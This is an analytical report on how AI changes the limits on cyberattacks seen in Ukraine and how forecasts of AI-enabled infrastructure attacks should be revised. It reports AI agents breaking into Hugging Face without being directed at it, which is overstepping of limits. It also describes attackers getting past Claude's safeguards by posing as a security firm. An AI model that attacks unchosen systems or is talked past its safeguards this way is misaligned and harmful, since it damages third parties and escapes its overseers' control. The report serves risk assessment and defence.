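To coordinate cyberattacks with an army, commanders have to tell the hackers which targets matter and when, but they may refuse for the sake of secrecy. Intelligence officers and front-line units also have to trust one another. Better hacking solves neither problem, but AI could help indirectly by making access quicker to obtain. Hackers might then be able to take down a phone network within a week of a commander's request, whereas in 2022 they would have needed months of notice. No known operation has tested this, and the best-coordinated attacks of the 2026 war on Iran relied on access that had taken Israel years to build.

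Defenders also need to coordinate. Ukraine, its allies and several companies each saw only part of what Russia was doing and had to combine what they knew. AI can read and translate reports far faster than people can, but a company may still withhold one that would embarrass it.

### The victim's recovery

Hand-operated switches kept Ukraine's hacker-caused blackouts short. AI doesn't make such a switch harder to close, or a destroyed server quicker to replace. The tests described here also don't measure how long a victim would need to get back to work, because they end when the model captures a hidden piece of data, takes over a network or gets its code to run.

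AI could make recovery slower by helping attackers find and erase backups. The hackers who attacked Iran's Bank Sepah in 2025 found and erased the copies at its backup site, apparently without AI. An agent that can take over a corporate network could also search it for backups. But a backup disconnected from the network is as safe from an AI agent as from a human hacker.

Victims can use AI too, for instance to work out what an attacker changed, rewrite damaged software and check that it is safe to reconnect. These uses are plausible, but there is little public evidence of how much time they save after a destructive attack. Some delays are purely physical, such as shipping replacement modems after the Viasat attack.

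The number of simultaneous attacks is a bigger worry. Ukraine usually had to recover from one or a few serious attacks at a time, so repair crews and foreign experts could concentrate on them. If AI allowed an attacker to hit 50 utilities on the same night, their recovery plans might each be sound but all depend on the same few specialists. Ukraine's record does not show how well a country would cope with attacks on that scale, because Russia never managed them.

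### Who gains more?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that AI can speed up the discovery and repair of flaws, but may also make it easier for malicious people to exploit them. People who agree on both points still disagree about which effect is larger.

The case for defenders starts with their ownership of the software. They can search the source code before release, fix a flaw once for all users and, in some cases, prove that the flaw is gone. A well-maintained program also has a limited number of flaws, so a few years of intensive searching might leave far fewer for attackers to find.

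Defenders have also had the strongest tools first. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to about 200 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic says it later released a single model in two forms. Fable 5 is available to everyone and blocks dangerous cyber work, while Mythos 5 lacks those blocks and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI has a similar programme for Astra called Trusted Access for Cyber.

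How long this head start lasts depends mainly on open-weight models, which anybody can download and run without the developer's filters. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the gap holds, a comparable open model would appear between January and April 2027. Even before then, the filters can't be relied on. The Chinese group in Anthropic's 2025 report got Claude's help partly by pretending to work for a security company running legitimate tests.

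The argument that AI favors attackers is that finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. Releasing the fix can put users who wait at greater risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitBench, closely matches this situation. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the program that runs code inside Chrome, along with the fixes, and checks whether the model can turn the flaws into working attacks. Astra got the maximum score. OpenAI suspects that Astra remembered some of the flaws from its training data, but Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

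Browsers usually update themselves within days of a fix, but industrial equipment takes much longer. A power or water company has to check that an update won't disturb the process the device controls, and it may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install it. A plant that installs fixes once a year would still be exposed when a four-to-seven-month head start ran out. Some devices stay in use long after the manufacturer has stopped supplying updates. Many owners of small systems also connect their controls directly to the internet, as was the case with the controllers that Iran-affiliated hackers attacked in 2026. No software fix protects those controls if the password is weak.

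Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more therefore probably depends on the target. It seems likely to favour defenders of popular software that updates itself, and of large companies that can pay experts to check what the models find. It seems likely to favour attackers against small utilities, hospitals and old industrial equipment, at least for the next few years. Weak defences there are worrying in a war, though a utility with hand-operated switches may still recover quickly.

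### The limits compared

The ratings in this table describe what AI changes for an attacker, after allowing for what defenders gain.

| Limit in Ukraine | What AI changes for attackers | What AI changes for defenders | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled labour | Agents do most of the work of a break-in, at falling cost | Agents search for weaknesses, but experts must sort out false alarms | Loosened |
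| Time to gain access | Models find their own way into some corporate networks; no fully hardened target fell in Irregular's tests | Owners can test their own networks with the same models | Partly loosened |
| Supply of new tools | Models find and exploit unknown flaws within days | Models write fixes and could make proofs cheaper, but installation is slow | Loosened |
| Knowledge of industrial systems | A model completed a simulated, undefended industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts | Specialised assistants and imitation networks, mostly still in research | Partly loosened |
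| Control over spread | Agents may attack systems that nobody chose | Little direct help | Unchanged |
| Coordination | Agents work together well; links with an army still depend on people | Faster sharing of reports, if organisations are willing | Partly loosened |
| The victim's recovery | Backups may be easier to find; manual switching and offline copies still work | Possibly faster diagnosis and rebuilding | Unchanged for a single attack; untested for many at once |

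## How should forecasts of AI-enabled attacks change?

AI loosens some of the limits on cyberattacks seen in Ukraine but not others, so forecasters can't simply reuse the low probabilities that would have suited that war, or predict a national blackout from a model's test score alone. Most current methods estimate what attackers could do with AI. Few estimate how many people would lose a service and for how long, which is what the alarming predictions of 2022 got wrong.

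### How people forecast AI-enabled attacks now

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecasts in words that stand for fixed ranges of probability. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" (at least 95%) make parts of a break-in more effective and so make cyber threats more frequent and intense. It thought it "unlikely" (25 to 35%) that anyone would develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027, and a "realistic possibility" (40 to 50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by then if defences lagged or did not change.

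These forecasts are mostly about capability and exposure. Hackers may not attack a power company that becomes more vulnerable, and if they do, its customers may not lose power. The analysts did expect the volume and impact of break-ins to rise, but they didn't say by how much.

AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of skill at which a model needs stronger precautions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Google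 DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels.

A threshold shows when to act, but not how much harm to expect. Whether a model reaches OpenAI's threshold depends only on what the model can do, and OpenAI separately assesses how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place. Critical is the top level, so the scale can't distinguish Astra from a more dangerous successor. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that month.

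Other researchers divide an attack into steps and look for the ones where AI helps most. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) chose seven typical kinds of attack based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then identified the steps that take attackers the most time, effort or skill, and tested whether AI could reduce what those steps require. Their method estimates how much time, effort and skill attackers need, not how likely an attack is to cause harm. The seven kinds do not include sabotage of industrial control systems, although the paper gives Stuxnet as an example of an attack through unknown flaws.

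In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), a team led by the non-profit SaferAI, tried to estimate the harm from nine kinds of attack, including sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does, to get an expected loss in dollars per year. They calculated this loss for attackers without useful AI and for attackers with an AI that could pass certain tests. In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss.

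The inputs are weaker than the structure. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight kinds of attack, including both kinds of infrastructure sabotage, the team asked a language model to play five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible ones. For the ransomware attacks, which both groups estimated, the human experts expected a far larger increase in losses than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues present their results as illustrations rather than forecasts, and they left out how defenders would react.

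Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts and superforecasters directly estimated the chance of harm, specifically events in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of at least one such event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Together, these answers imply a chance of roughly 15 to 18% by that date. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, but the published summary gives no separate probability for cyberattacks.

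In another survey, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks above 10%, even if governments and organisations made pragmatic efforts to prevent it. They gave more than 5% to each of the 24 risks listed. If those risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be more than 70% likely. The risks surely overlap, but it is still worth showing the combined figure to the respondents, because they answered the questions one at a time and some might not accept the total.

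Questions on forecasting platforms are the easiest to score. Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that, before 2025, people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country. They gave 10% to a major cyberattack that used a language model "in some important way" over the same period. The gap makes sense, since attackers can make important use of AI without causing a billion dollars of damage. No such disaster occurred, so the 1% forecast scores very well. They also gave 48% to a Chinese cyberattack on Taiwan's electricity infrastructure before 2030. That question's title sets no minimum size for a blackout, so a reader can't tell from it whether 48% is alarming.

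| Method | What it estimates | Harm or capability? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC assessment | How AI will change threats and vulnerability by 2027 | Mostly capability | No amount of harm |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds | Whether a model has reached a level of skill | Capability | No particular attacker or victim |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | How much AI cuts attackers' costs at difficult steps | Capability | No probability of harm |
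| Murray and colleagues | Expected loss per year | Harm | Defenders' reaction; extreme losses |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Chance of a deadly or very costly AI-driven event | Harm | No separate figure for cyberattacks |
| Metaculus | Chance of a $1 billion disaster attributed to an AI cyberattack | Harm | Depends on who gets the blame |

### Estimates of capability age quickly

The pre-war forecasts about Ukraine overestimated harm, whereas estimates of AI's hacking skill have soon become outdated as models improved. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts thought the models of the time might raise the chance of a successful malware attack by 5 to 10%. By December 2025, OpenAI's models had gone from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking challenges in three months, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity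 risk, company says* (2025). The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity, and eight months later it was dealing with a model that might be at the Critical level.

The weak points of AI hackers also change. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 private challenges, and it solved 11. It solved 40% of those on staying hidden and similar skills but only 6% of those on exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra later showed the opposite pattern in tests by Irregular, which had supplied the earlier challenges when it was called Pattern Labs. The two sets of tests differed, so the comparison is rough. But a defender who concluded in early 2025 that AI attackers would get stuck on exploiting flaws would have been badly wrong by late 2026.

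The NCSC's judgement about fully automated attacks is harder to grade. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was an accident, but it looks much like the kind of automation the NCSC had called unlikely. One case does not show that the NCSC was wrong, since it had put the chance at 25 to 35% and warned that technical surprise was likely. Readers who took "unlikely" to mean "not before 2027" risked being unprepared.

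Forecasters should estimate capability and harm separately, and they should date the capability estimate and revise it with each major new model. If one number covers both, an underestimate of capability can hide an overestimate of harm.

### Ask how many people, and for how long

The 2022 forecasts of "massive" attacks had no measure of damage. A better forecast would give a probability for each of several thresholds. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance that a cyberattack cuts off electricity to at least 100,000 customers for an hour, for a day and for a week. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine would have met the first threshold but not the other two. The drop in probability as the outage gets longer shows how much the forecaster expects repairs to help.

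Forecasters should use a separate scale of outage severity for each service. Engineers in Ukraine restored power within hours after cyberattacks on the grid, but Kyivstar's customers waited days for mobile service and the justice ministry took a month to restore its registers. A forecaster who concluded from the power cuts that hackers cause only short outages would have underestimated both.

The number of customers affected and the hours of disruption are also easier to check than financial losses, as the guesswork about NotPetya's cost to Ukraine showed. Financial losses are still a useful measure when damage spreads across many companies, but a forecasting question that uses them should specify whose estimate will count.

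### Estimate the pace and the response

Russia could not regain lost access quickly enough, and AI helps attackers replace it. Forecasters should therefore consider attacks in the sixth month of a war as well as on the first day. For example, they could estimate how many attacks per month will disrupt a service for more than a day.

An annual total doesn't show whether attacks are spread out or come all at once. In the calculation Murray and colleagues use, 120 attacks on one night cause the same expected loss as ten a month for a year, if each has the same chance of success and does the same damage. Repair crews might cope with ten a month but not with 120 at once.

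Forecasters also need to account for what defenders will do. The NCSC rightly made its forecast about critical systems conditional on defences lagging, and it judged that a large proportion of systems would almost certainly fail to keep pace. It gave no matching forecast for systems that do keep pace. A complete forecast would include a probability for each case and an estimate of how many systems fall into each.

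Murray and colleagues left defence out partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI sooner. There is some evidence that defenders are moving quickly. In June 2026, the NCSC's director of operations said the British government was using AI to find flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*). Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that the NCSC's chief executive expected more pressure on organisations but thought the long-term effect could be positive if software suppliers used such tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" and warns that the advantage may be temporary. OpenAI sells these tools, so it has a reason to urge defenders to hurry, but old industrial equipment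 does get fixes much more slowly than attackers get new models.

If defenders' advantage is temporary, forecasts should give a probability for each year instead of a single one for "the next five years." The danger to a water utility might be low while only trusted companies have the strongest models, rise when comparable open models appear, and fall again once the utility replaces its exposed controllers.

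Ukraine's blackouts were short partly because of its engineers and manual switches. A forecaster who uses that record as a base rate and then lowers it because "defenders will respond" counts the same defence twice. The forecaster should instead adjust for the difference between Ukraine's defenders and those of the country in question.

### Ask what else the attacker could use

An attacker whose missiles can't reach its target, like Iran against the United States, has more reason to try a cyberattack than Russia had in Ukraine. So a forecast should start by naming an attacker, what it wants and the easiest way for it to get that. The Frontier Model Forum already advises AI companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. These scenarios could easily include the attacker's other options too.

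Forecasters should also ask how much harm AI itself adds. This is called uplift, the extra harm an attacker does with AI than the same attacker would do without it, and counting "AI-enabled" attacks doesn't measure it. Programmers of every kind now use AI, so before long almost any malware will contain some AI-written code. A forecasting question that counts any "AI-assisted" attack will then resolve Yes whenever a serious attack happens, even if AI made no difference.

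A better approach is to ask about the same harm under different assumptions about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. The 1.2 percentage point difference is an estimate of the uplift from those capabilities. Researchers could likewise ask for the annual chance of a week-long regional blackout, first with today's models and then with a model that reliably takes over a defended industrial network.

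The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast cybercrime losses under slow and rapid AI progress. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. The experts expected losses to be only about 50% higher in the rapid scenario, even though AI in that scenario matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. They may have allowed for better defences or found the rapid scenario hard to imagine. The slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant, already looks out of date because agents now break into networks by themselves. Many respondents expected deception to drive the losses, so these figures are a poor guide to the risk of cyberattacks that cause blackouts.

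### Write rules that somebody can apply

A probability is useful only if people can later agree on what happened. The unresolved question about the Polish turbine depends on whether a "shutdown" is physical damage. Question writers should decide beforehand whether a machine that stops and restarts, ruined firmware, or a failed attempt would count. If a question requires an attacker's identity, they should also specify whose judgement will settle it.

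Forecasts should also allow for attacks that stay secret past the deadline. A forecasting platform could give a provisional answer at the deadline and a final one 18 months later, which would have been late enough to count both the October 2022 blackout in Ukraine and the turbine shutdown in Poland. Forecasters would wait longer for their scores, but a final "No" would be better evidence that no attack had happened.

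Some current predictions meet part of this standard. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights (the numbers that make up a model) of a closed model, one its developer keeps private. The event is specific, and the publishers have promised to grade the prediction in 2027. It needs only a probability and a definition of "AI-led" to be a proper forecast.

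An organisation that publishes a scenario in which AI agents black out a country should label it as a worst case and either give its probability or say plainly that it has no estimate. It should also publish what it expects to happen. Murray and colleagues point out that a small chance of an enormous loss can dominate an expected loss, and that experts are bad at allowing for this by intuition. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

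### Many campaigns, each unlikely to end in disaster

If AI makes hacking campaigns easy enough to run in large numbers, a disaster can become much more likely even though each campaign will probably fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each serious campaign against a country's power companies has a 0.1% chance of causing a week-long power cut for a million people. If the campaigns are independent, the chance of at least one such power cut in n campaigns is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is about 2% for 20 campaigns and about 39% for 500.

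Better defence helps, but only a large improvement would offset the increase in campaigns. If defenders halve the chance of disaster in each campaign, 500 campaigns still carry about a 22% chance of at least one disaster. To bring that back to 2%, defenders would have to cut the original chance per campaign by a factor of 25.

Real campaigns are neither independent nor equally dangerous. An attacker with 20 good teams would probably send them after the most important targets first. The other 480 campaigns, run mostly by AI, might go after smaller companies. If each of those campaigns has only a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, the overall chance of a disaster falls from 39% to about 7%.

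Campaigns can also succeed or fail together if the same software, backup plan or manual switches protect every power company in the country. Suppose there is a 90% chance that this shared protection holds, so that no campaign can cause a disaster, and a 10% chance that it fails, so that each campaign has a 1% chance of causing one. The average chance of disaster is still 0.1% per campaign, but the chance of at least one disaster in 500 campaigns is now only about 10%.

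| Invented case | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 20 independent campaigns at 0.1% each | 2% |
| 500 independent campaigns at 0.1% each | 39% |
| 500 independent campaigns at 0.05% each | 22% |
| 20 campaigns at 0.1% and 480 at 0.01%, all independent | 7% |
| 500 campaigns that share one protection, averaging 0.1% each | 10% |

The expected number of disasters in the last row is 0.5, the same as in the second row, so the last row is less reassuring than it looks. The disasters are bunched together, so a country usually has none but has about five if the common protection fails. Its repair crews would then face several disasters at once.

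Campaigns also affect one another. A failed attack may reveal a flaw that defenders fix everywhere, which makes the next campaign weaker. Other attackers may learn from a successful one. If many attacks happen at once, defenders have less time for each, and outages that would have lasted hours may last days. A forecaster who can't estimate these effects can still calculate the forecast with and without them and publish the range.

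### The case against taking comfort from Ukraine

One reason for expecting little from hackers, that Russia could use missiles instead, does not apply to criminals and terrorists. Criminals have also caused longer disruptions than Sandworm's blackouts. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down for several days, which caused fuel shortages in the eastern United States. In August 2022 another attack disrupted parts of England's health service for weeks.

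But criminals have other ways to make money, including fraud, which draws less government attention than a blackout. Terrorists may want mass harm, but attacks with guns and vehicles need far less preparation than an attack on a power grid. AI weakens this argument about terrorists by reducing the preparation a grid attack needs. Murray and colleagues excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic, and they acknowledge that their method has trouble with attacks that don't yet happen. If there are no attackers today, multiplying their number can't produce a useful forecast. Forecasters have to estimate the new number from scratch, and the war in Ukraine provides almost no evidence for that estimate.

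A more serious problem for the comparison is that other victims may be less prepared than Ukraine was. Ukraine had faced Russian hackers for eight years by 2022, whereas a small utility in a peaceful country may never have dealt with a destructive attack. Panellists in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) thought existing incentives and liability rules often encourage organisations to accumulate risk rather than invest in security and resilience. OpenAI lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among problems that have persisted for decades.

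Peace also helps the victim, because repair crews can work without being shelled, spare parts can arrive by road, and neighbouring regions can send engineers. A peacetime utility may therefore be easier to break into than Ukraine's were and still recover quickly, provided its staff can run the equipment without computers. Forecasters can check this by asking when the staff last did so, and if they never have, Ukraine's six-hour blackout is the wrong base rate for recovery time.

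Another country might also get less foreign help than Ukraine did. Most of Ukraine's help arrived after the first days, so lacking it would matter more in a long campaign than in an opening strike, and AI makes long campaigns easier. A country that plans to defend itself with American AI models should also allow for losing them at short notice. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

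An AI system that acts on its own has the least in common with the attackers in Ukraine. Russia apparently held back for reasons that such a system may not share, such as fear of NATO and the value of spying. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to target it. The past behavior of states is therefore a poor guide to which targets an AI system would choose or how often it would attack. It is a better guide to the damage, because a disconnected backup survives whatever the intruder wants. The known incidents are too few, and depended too much on mistakes in the test setup, to support an estimate of annual probability. Forecasts should treat this case separately and give it a wide range.

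The last objection is that some disasters are bad enough to prepare for even if they are unlikely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence and argues that waiting for definitive evidence may itself be risky. This is right, but it is a reason to prepare for an attack and doesn't make one more likely. A government can put the chance of a week-long blackout at 1% and still pay for offline backups and practice with manual controls, which are cheap and also useful against storms and missiles. More expensive measures require a careful estimate of the disaster's probability and how much the measure would reduce it. Without that estimate, almost any precaution looks worthwhile if the imagined disaster is large enough.

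### Which changes raise a forecast and which lower it

The table shows how each change would usually affect the probability of a long, widespread outage, compared with a forecast based only on the attacker's skill.

| Change | Usual effect | When the effect is different |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how long the outage lasts | Lowers it | Little change if people have no substitute for the service |
| Estimate a sustained pace | Raises it, because AI helps attackers replace lost access | Little change if there are few suitable targets |
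| Include defenders' response | Lowers it | Little change for old equipment that rarely gets fixes |
| Ask what else the attacker could use | Lowers it for states with missiles | Raises it for attackers with no other way to reach the target |
| Allow for shared protections | Lowers the chance of at least one disaster | Raises the number of disasters if the protection fails |
| Allow for unprepared victims or absent help | Raises it | Little change if staff can work by hand |
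| Treat AI systems with their own aims separately | Widens the range | No record exists to show the direction |
| State probabilities, rules and worst cases clearly | No fixed effect | Usually lowers forecasts that began as worst cases |

For electricity, forecasters should usually make their largest downward correction for duration and their largest upward correction for pace. The evidence for the pace correction comes from tests and a few accidents rather than from a war, so they should be ready to revise that correction as soon as an attacker tries to sustain a campaign with AI.
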